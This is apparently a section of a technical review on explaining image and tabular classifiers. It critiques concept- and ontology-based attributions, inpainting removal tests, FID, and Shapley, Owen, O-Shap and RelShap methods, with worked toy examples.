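For the class "volleyball", all the models relied on hair. SigLIP and one of the CLIP models also relied on smiling faces, and "youth" was among SigLIP's top three concepts. These could be signs of bias in the training photographs. But youth can't be removed from an image separately from the person. SAM 3 presumably outlined a young player, and removing the player also removes a uniform and a typical pose. The fall in confidence is evidence that SigLIP uses something in the region Gemma 3 named "youth", but that may not be the player's age. Testing whether age matters would require replacing the player with an older one in the same pose.

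### What the ontology contributes

The ontologies in the earlier systems contain knowledge that people recorded independently of any classifier, while OCCAM's consists of the classifier's test results, with names from a language model. A user who doubts a statement about feathers can therefore look up the evidence nodes behind it and inspect the edited photographs, which isn't possible with ReEx, where a term leads back only to annotations. But OCCAM's ontology can't add what experts know about birds or volleyball.

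The researchers tested whether the graph leads to better reports. A language model wrote reports from the same results, supplied as a plain text summary, a JSON file, or the graph, which it could query. Raters scored how well each report fitted a set of images on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Raters | Text | JSON | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.70 |
| Four language models (average) | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.80 |

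The ontology scored highest with every group of raters, but the evidence is limited. The reports covered only five classes. The 30 human raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and were not domain experts. They rated the ontology 0.15 points higher than plain text. Russo and colleagues describe these ratings as a check on the language models, not a formal user study. One of the four language models, Gemma 27B, also appears to be the model that proposed the concepts.

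The raters compared the reports with images, not with the classifier's behaviour, so a report that mentions plumage will seem to fit photographs of macaws whether or not the classifier uses plumage. NEURON's ratings have the same weakness.

It's also unclear whether the gain comes from the ontology or from the ability to run queries. The count and average for "feathers" need no logical reasoning, so an ordinary database could compute them. Giving the language model the same results in such a database would distinguish between the two explanations.

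Russo and colleagues run HermiT, a program that draws logical conclusions from an ontology, mainly to check consistency. HermiT can confirm, for instance, that each removal is linked only to images and concepts. This would help catch mistakes when someone merges graphs from several classifiers, but it wouldn't catch a false statement about a classifier. For example, if SAM 3 outlined a branch when given the word "beak", the graph would still be consistent.

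### Whether the drops are causal

Russo and colleagues describe their scores as causal contributions. OCCAM changes the input and not the classifier, so the edit must have caused any change in the output. However, every edit both removes an object and paints something new in its place, and either could have caused the change.

Inpainting is a better choice than the grey patches that LIME often uses, because grey patches make an image look unnatural, which can itself lower the classifier's probability. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) covered part of a freight car in a photograph with a grey patch, and the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. It fell to 0.003 when they greyed out the background and left the car visible. They also removed the birds from 1,000 photographs, using an older inpainting model than LaMa.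 A classifier still identified the species in 8.9% of the inpainted photographs, compared with 13.3% after greying out the bird and 26.4% after blurring it.

To rule out artefacts, Russo and colleagues report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original and edited images. This measure uses a neural network to describe each image by 2,048 numbers, then compares the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\bigr)$$

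Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the averages of these numbers for the original and edited images, and $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ describe how the numbers vary together. FID is 0 if the averages and the variation are identical. OCCAM's edits scored 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured 30.5 for LIME's usual patches of uniform colour and 6.7 when LaMa filled the same kind of gaps. The comparison is rough because LIME removes many patches at once and because FID can behave inconsistently across sample sizes, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes.

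Russo and colleagues conclude that the drops reflect "genuine causal effects" of removing the concepts. The low FID values suggest that the edited images look realistic as a group, but they can't support a conclusion about individual edits. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs. If editing turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, FID could stay near 0 although every image had changed completely. FID can also miss details that matter to a particular classifier. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that FID's features correspond almost directly to the classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset, and can miss anything that doesn't help to tell those classes apart.

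A low FID can be a sign that a removal failed, because leaving the object in place would give the lowest score. Lindl and colleagues found that LaMa sometimes redraws the object it is supposed to remove. In one photograph, the mask didn't quite cover three rose hips, and LaMa redrew them from the remaining edges. With a larger mask, it painted background instead. In other examples, extending the mask by 8 pixels greatly reduced the classifier's confidence. Russo and colleagues' description of the removal step doesn't mention enlarging the masks. If LaMa drew a new beak on the macaw, that would explain why removing the beak made no difference.

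Large masks cause the opposite problem. *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva et al., 2021), which introduced LaMa, avoided test masks covering more than half of an image. The comparison with CE-FAM excluded only masks covering at least 99%. If a bird fills 80% of a photograph, LaMa must generate most of the new picture, and the classifier's confidence may fall partly because the result looks odd. Publishing FID separately for small and large masks would show how serious this is. For individual edits, one could also have LaMa replace an equally large piece of background and subtract the resulting drop in confidence from the concept's score.

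A newer inpainting model might draw better backgrounds but add its own artefacts. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that latent diffusion, a common type of inpainting model, slightly alters the whole image, not only the masked part. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask removes this side effect.

The effects of removing objects can also be checked on real photographs, without inpainting. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had already used object removal to test vision models, though only for objects that covered less than 30% of an image. For 34% of the objects they tested with one classifier, removing some other object lowered the object's score more than removing the object itself. OCCAM's graph could be queried for such cases, which would be more informative than learning that "macaw" depends on a macaw.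 Shetty and colleagues also found that removing cars made a network worse at marking roads and sidewalks, so they compared real street photographs with and without cars. The overlap between the predicted and the true sidewalk was 0.67 in the 258 photographs with cars and 0.40 in the 149 without. Inpainting artefacts can't explain that gap, although streets without cars may differ in other ways.

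## When a statement about a concept is true of the classifier

OCCAM queries the classifier about every concept in its reports, while ReEx sends no further queries once it has the SHAP values. Yet both end in the same kind of statement, such as that the classifier relies on plumage or on neutrophil degranulation. To get from feature attributions to such a statement about a concept $C$, one has to assume three things:

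1. The attributions are right, so the features with high scores are the ones the classifier uses.
2. The mapping is right, so those features belong under $C$.
3. Relying on features under $C$ amounts to relying on $C$.

The last assumption can fail even when the other two hold, because a term can cover hundreds of genes that the classifier ignores, as with ReEx. It can also fail even when the classifier uses every feature under $C$.

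### Three small models

In the following models, every feature is 0 or 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. Every feature is 1 in the input being explained. $C$ covers exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the mapping can't be wrong. The Shapley values are exact.

| Model | Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Fall in output without $x_1$ | Fall without $x_2$ | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
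| $x_1-x_2$ | +1 and −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a classifier that computes $x_1-x_2$, any method that averages absolute SHAP values, as ReEx does, rates both features as important. But removing both leaves the output unchanged at 0. If the features are the expression levels of two keratinization genes, the output doesn't change when both rise or fall by the same amount. Someone who reads that the classifier "relies on keratinization" would expect it to treat strongly and weakly keratinized tumours differently. A more accurate description would be that it relies on the difference in expression between these two genes.

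With $\max(x_1,x_2)$, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes $C$ look irrelevant. Hospital records often contain this kind of duplication, which is why Doctor XAI masks a whole category of diagnosis codes. OCCAM can underestimate the importance of a bird's beak or feathers for the same reason. Shapley values work well for this model because each feature receives $1/2$, and these add up to the full effect of 1.

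In $x_1x_2x_3$, every feature is necessary. The Shapley values of the two features under $C$ add up to 2/3, but removing $C$ lowers the output by 1, and treating $C$ as a single unit gives it a Shapley value of 1/2.

A feature can affect a classifier's output even when its attribution, computed exactly, is 0. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs 1 when only $x_1$ is present or when only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are present, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are 0 because positive and negative contributions cancel out, yet removing $x_1$ from the full input raises the output from 0 to 1. A system that looks up only the highest-scoring features in the ontology would not look up any of these three.

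### A concept as one player

To score $C$ as a unit, one can run the Shapley calculation with groups of features as the players. If the only players are $C$ and $x_3$, there are just two orders in which they can join, and for the product model

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\bigl[v(C)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{3\})\bigr]=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

Adding up single-feature attributions is easier, but those attributions don't account for the groups. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls these sums "trivial" group explainers.

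For models like this one, the sum also grows with the number of features under $C$, so adding up attributions can favour large ontology terms over small ones. If the output is the product of 99 features under $C$ and one outside it, each feature gets 1/100, and the sum for $C$ is 0.99. If $C$ is instead treated as a single player, it and the outside feature get 1/2 each, because neither changes the output without the other.

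The way someone records the data matters too. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses the credit model $\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here $x_1$ counts payments less than three months late, $x_2$ counts payments more than three months late, and $x_3$ is income. A bank could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. If the formula is adjusted to match, the model still gives everyone the same output.

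Take a person with no short delays, 40 long ones and an income of 20, and compare them with a baseline of all zeros:

| Recorded features | Features that raise the output to about 1 by themselves | Sum for late payments | Late payments as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| short delays, long delays, income | long delays, income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all delays, long delays, income | all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |

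Chen and colleagues prove that recoding the features within the group does not change the score in the last column, as long as the recoding loses no information. This is useful for medical data, because hospitals may record the same condition with different numbers of codes.

The score still depends on how one groups the other features. Suppose an output is the product of ten features under $C$ and ten outside it. If the ten outside form a second group, $C$ gets 1/2, but if they remain separate players, $C$ gets 1/11. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different groupings. They also point out that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

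The calculation also requires every feature to belong to exactly one group. ICD-9 meets this condition at any one level, because each code has a single category. The Gene Ontology doesn't, because a gene has about 15 terms on average. Someone has to decide whether a gene counts towards keratinization or another of its processes, and that decision can change the scores of both groups.

### Dividing a group's credit

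The Owen value gives credit to individual features while still respecting the groups. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a two-step procedure: the groups first receive Shapley values as players, and the members of each group then divide its share by the same rule. For a feature $i$ in group $G$,

$$\omega_i=\sum_{T}\sum_{K}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup K)\bigr]$$

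where $m$ is the number of groups, $T$ is any set of other groups, $Q_T$ contains all the features in those groups, and $K$ is any set of other members of $G$.

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can join, while an Owen value uses only the orders that keep each group together. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the last feature to join gets all the credit, because the product is 0 until then.

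| Order | Feature that gets the credit | Keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ together |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $x_3$ | yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | $x_3$ | yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | $x_2$ | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | $x_1$ | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | $x_2$ | no |
| 2, 3, 1 | $x_1$ | no |

Over all six orders, each feature gets the credit twice, so each has a value of 1/3. Over the four orders that keep the features under $C$ together, those two features get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. The values of the two features under $C$ now add up to the 1/2 that $C$ gets as a single player.

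Naudot and colleagues illustrate the method with a fraud detector that uses a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides a user's location). All three suggest that someone is logging in from a suspicious place. Treating them as one player measures their combined effect, which the Owen value then divides among them. In another example, diagnosing a disease from symptoms, switching from Shapley to Owen values changes the order of the most important symptoms, although the classifier is the same.

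### O-Shap's condition on hierarchies

The official SHAP software can already calculate Owen values for images, grouping pixels into a grid of rectangles. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (February 2026), Zhou, Xiao and Weng argue that such values are only as good as the groups used to calculate them. Their method builds a hierarchy of image segments and divides credit from the largest segments down to single pixels.

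The hierarchy must have the "positive T-property", which means that if the classifier recognises a category in a segment, it also recognises that category in every larger segment containing the first. For example, if the classifier recognises a dog from its face alone, it must also recognise the dog in any larger segment that includes the face. A grid can violate this condition because a large rectangle may add so much background that the classifier no longer recognises the dog.

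O-Shap starts with small segments bounded by visible edges. It runs the classifier on each one with the rest of the image masked, merges neighbouring segments that get similar scores, and repeats this until one segment covers the whole image. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the result satisfies their condition, but the proof assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts, which isn't true for many classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a high score only when exactly one of two neighbouring segments is visible. Each segment scores high by itself, so O-Shap can merge them, but the merged segment scores low.

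The groups in O-Shap also come from the classifier's scores, not from an ontology. Two neighbouring segments may be grouped because they have the same influence, even if they show different things. But one could use the same condition to check an existing hierarchy. If a classifier predicts a disease from the codes in one ICD-9 category but not from the other codes in the larger block, a single score for the block would hide that difference.

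Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods on ResNet50, using images with marked objects. The other methods included ordinary SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical version of SHAP.

| | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline (mIoU) | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Concentration of the heat map on the object (EBPG) | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with the box around the object (Bbox) | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
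| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap follows outlines better than SHAP but is clearly worse on boxes, and the difference in concentration is negligible. All three measures compare the heat map with the area people marked as the object, so a correct explanation would score badly if the classifier recognised cows by the grass around them. The researchers also list a measure based on how predictions change when the input changes, which would be more relevant here, but they don't include it in their table of results.

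They also tested O-Shap on the Adult Income data, where its attributions for different features were correlated in much the same way as the features themselves. They count this as an improvement over SHAP. But a classifier can use one of two correlated features and ignore the other. A correct explanation of that classifier should not reproduce the correlation.

### Inputs that could never occur

SHAP often has to run the classifier on combinations of feature values that don't exist. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant aged 35. The bank's table has a column for age and another for life stage (young, middle or older), which is determined by age. When Kernel SHAP keeps the applicant's age and takes the other values from a 63-year-old, it runs the classifier on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The training data contains no such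 person, so the output may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attributions.

RelShap, published in August 2026, excludes these inputs by using rules from the database. It finds the rules in three places: the database's own definitions, the query that produced the table, and the data. The most important kind is a functional dependency, in which one column determines another, as age determines life stage. RelShap then calculates Shapley values as follows:

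1. It chooses a set of features to keep, such as age alone.
2. It fills in every value that the kept features determine, here the life stage "middle".
3. It takes the remaining values from another applicant, in a way that breaks none of the rules.
4. It queries the classifier and uses the answer in the Shapley formula.

In the loan example, Kernel SHAP gives life stage the highest attribution, about 0.23. RelShap gives it 0 and ranks age first. Both calculations are exact and use no sampling, so the difference comes entirely from which inputs are permitted.

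A test with a known answer uses a model built to output 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else. An added term, whose strength is increased from 0 to 10, depends on life stage but takes effect only for impossible combinations, so only age affects the output for real people.

| Method | Combinations that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
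| RelShap | 0% |

Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap both estimate from the data which combinations are realistic. They handled the added term better than Kernel SHAP but still ranked life stage first for many people. RelShap always ranked age first. In a second test with four features, its attributions did not change as the term grew stronger, but the other methods' attributions did.

This test strongly favours RelShap because the misleading term was deliberately placed where RelShap never evaluates the classifier, but results from real data suggest that the problem is common. Across nine datasets, the usual methods violated at least one functional dependency in 64% to 74% of combinations on average, depending on the algorithm and the type of dataset. Enforcing the dependencies changed the top three features by an average Jaccard distance of 0.45. For comparison, replacing one of the three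 features gives a distance of 0.5.

NEURON could benefit from a similar approach. It calculates its embedding and its category counts from the same SNOMED codes, but SHAP can combine one patient's embedding with another patient's counts, and that combination may not correspond to any list of diagnoses.

RelShap is much less useful for gene expression. Related genes tend to rise and fall together, but one gene's level rarely determines another's exactly. Searching the data for rules could even make the explanations worse. In a dataset of 98 tumours, a precisely measured gene may have a different value in every tumour, so it would appear to determine every other gene. If every gene were like this, knowing any one of them would fix the whole profile, and all genes would get the same attribution. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules first, and they acknowledge that false rules from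 small datasets would distort the explanations.

### Whether to credit what the classifier reads

Excluding impossible inputs also changes what an attribution means. Suppose 40% of applicants are "older", and a classifier outputs 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, using only the life-stage column. For a 63-year-old, the output is 0.6 above average. Kernel SHAP gives all 0.6 to life stage and nothing to age. RelShap's definition gives 0.3 to each, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output.

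Kernel SHAP correctly identifies the column that the classifier uses, while RelShap identifies the facts about a person that determine the result. An auditor deciding which column to delete needs Kernel SHAP, but RelShap is more useful to a customer who wants to know whether age affected the decision, because a classifier that uses life stage does treat people differently by age.

The same choice arises with correlated features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X_1$ partly causes $X_2$. If an explainer fixes $X_1$ and draws $X_2$ independently, it misses the influence that $X_1$ has through $X_2$. If it fixes $X_2$ and draws values of $X_1$ consistent with it, $X_2$ gets credit for information about its cause, $X_1$. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, avoids both problems by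 assigning credit to each causal link, but users must supply a diagram of which features cause which.

For genes, this choice can change which process appears in the explanation. If a gene for inflammation activates a gene for cell division, and the classifier uses only the second, the explanation based on Kernel SHAP is "cell division". A method that accounts for correlations may divide the credit between both processes. Readers can't tell which kind of reliance an explanation describes unless it specifies the method.

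### Attributions that change between runs

The assumption that the attributions are right may also fail, because most SHAP software relies on random sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. In one case, a model rejected a loan with high confidence. One run attributed the rejection mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, and another mainly to savings, checking account status and credit history.

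For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the most common top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. The attributions changed very little, but small changes can reorder features with similar scores.

A method can be more stable without being more accurate. Summarising the background data as a few clusters made the runs agree much more closely, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three features then often differed from those that Hwang and colleagues obtained with the full training data.

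Retraining the model also causes variation, and for the smaller datasets it usually caused more than the sampling did. Most of ReEx's datasets have fewer than 150 samples and far more features, so retraining may have an even larger effect there. Bensmail's models, for example, relied on different genes depending on how strongly training penalised large coefficients.

LIME has the same weakness. Knab and colleagues list instability as one of its five main problems, because its explanations can change with the random copies, small changes to the input, or the model. They add that people who see two different explanations can't tell whether the explainer or the classifier caused the difference.

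Hwang and colleagues studied features, not ontology terms, and a concept can be more or less stable than its features. If SHAP alternates between two keratinization genes, "keratinization" stays in the explanation. But in the rejected loan above, an ontology might place the credit amount and loan length under "loan terms", and savings and the checking account under "assets". The explanation would then change from "loan terms" to "assets".

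Enrichment tests can magnify such changes. Suppose a process contains 12 of a classifier's 1,213 genes. If two of those 12 are in the top ten, the hypergeometric probability is 0.004. If a new run replaces one of the two with a gene from outside the process, the probability rises to 0.095.

With ReEx, a change in one class can alter the explanation of another. In the toy graph, if a new run added a gene with term 6 to the green list, Selective staircase could no longer merge the red terms 5 and 6, even though the red class's genes had not changed.

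Researchers can check how stable each term is by repeating the attributions, putting each list through the ontology separately, and publishing how often each term appears, though this takes more computing time. A term that appears in 19 of 20 runs deserves more attention than one that appears in 8, but a term can be stable just because it is very broad.

### Testing the concept itself

More stable attributions would not fix the problem with $x_1-x_2$, because the attributions there were already exact. A direct test has to change all the features under the concept at once and query the classifier again. For a group of genes, one could take the new values from another tumour, which would preserve the correlations within the group, and repeat the test with many other tumours.

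The measured effect depends on the replacement values. Setting both features of $x_1-x_2$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged at 0. But if the replacements come from other samples, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 equally often, the new output is −1 in a quarter of cases, 0 in half and +1 in a quarter. The average change is 0, while the average absolute change is 1/2. Reporting both averages would show that the classifier uses these features but doesn't respond to them in a consistent direction.

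Doctor XAI already changes groups of features together, but it uses the results to train a decision tree whose rules refer to single codes. Publishing the average effect of masking each category would be a small addition that would directly support statements about categories.

A large effect still needs a comparison, because replacing any 40 genes may disturb a classifier. One can draw $B$ random groups of the same size, replace each in the same way, and calculate

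$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random groups with at least as large an effect as } C}{B+1}$$

Suppose replacing 40 keratinization genes lowers the probability of "basal" by 0.30. If only 3 of 999 random groups lower it by that much, $p$ is 0.004, and the keratinization group clearly matters more than most. If 400 do, $p$ is 0.40, and the classifier may depend on so many genes that naming any one process would be misleading.

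Random groups of genes are a fairly easy comparison, because genes in a known process tend to be expressed together. A harder comparison would use groups of genes that are equally correlated but share no ontology term. If those groups have the same effect, the classifier responds to correlated genes in general rather than to the ontology's group in particular.

Shuffling the mapping tests the whole system instead of one concept. Each gene receives another gene's full set of annotations, so the terms keep their sizes and overlaps but lose their connection to biology. Well-studied genes have more annotations, so the exchange is best made between genes with similar numbers of them. The system then runs again on the same attributions.

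ReEx would be easy to test this way because the test needs no new queries to the classifier. Its GenQ scores probably wouldn't fall much, since GenQ measures only how general the terms are. For GRAFT, one could train the hypergraph network on shuffled gene groups. If its most important genes then clustered in the shuffled groups, the clustering with real groups would reflect the network's design more than plant biology.

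Enrichment tests such as Bensmail's already include a version of these controls, since they compare gene lists with random ones. But they start from the attributions, so they can only show whether important features cluster under a term, not whether the classifier responds to the features under that term as a group.

None of the systems described here has compared the classifier's response to a concept with its response to random groups of the same size. Liartis and colleagues came close when they removed "gray" from their query about large cubes and checked how the network had classified the additional images.

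A concept that passes these tests may still share its features with another. Suppose "keratinization" has 40 genes in the data, "skin development" has 60, and 30 belong to both. One can separately replace the values of the 10 genes found only under keratinization, the 30 found only under skin development, and the 30 shared genes, then compare each effect with the effects of replacing random groups of the same size. If only the shared genes have an unusual effect, the classifier's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one name over the other.
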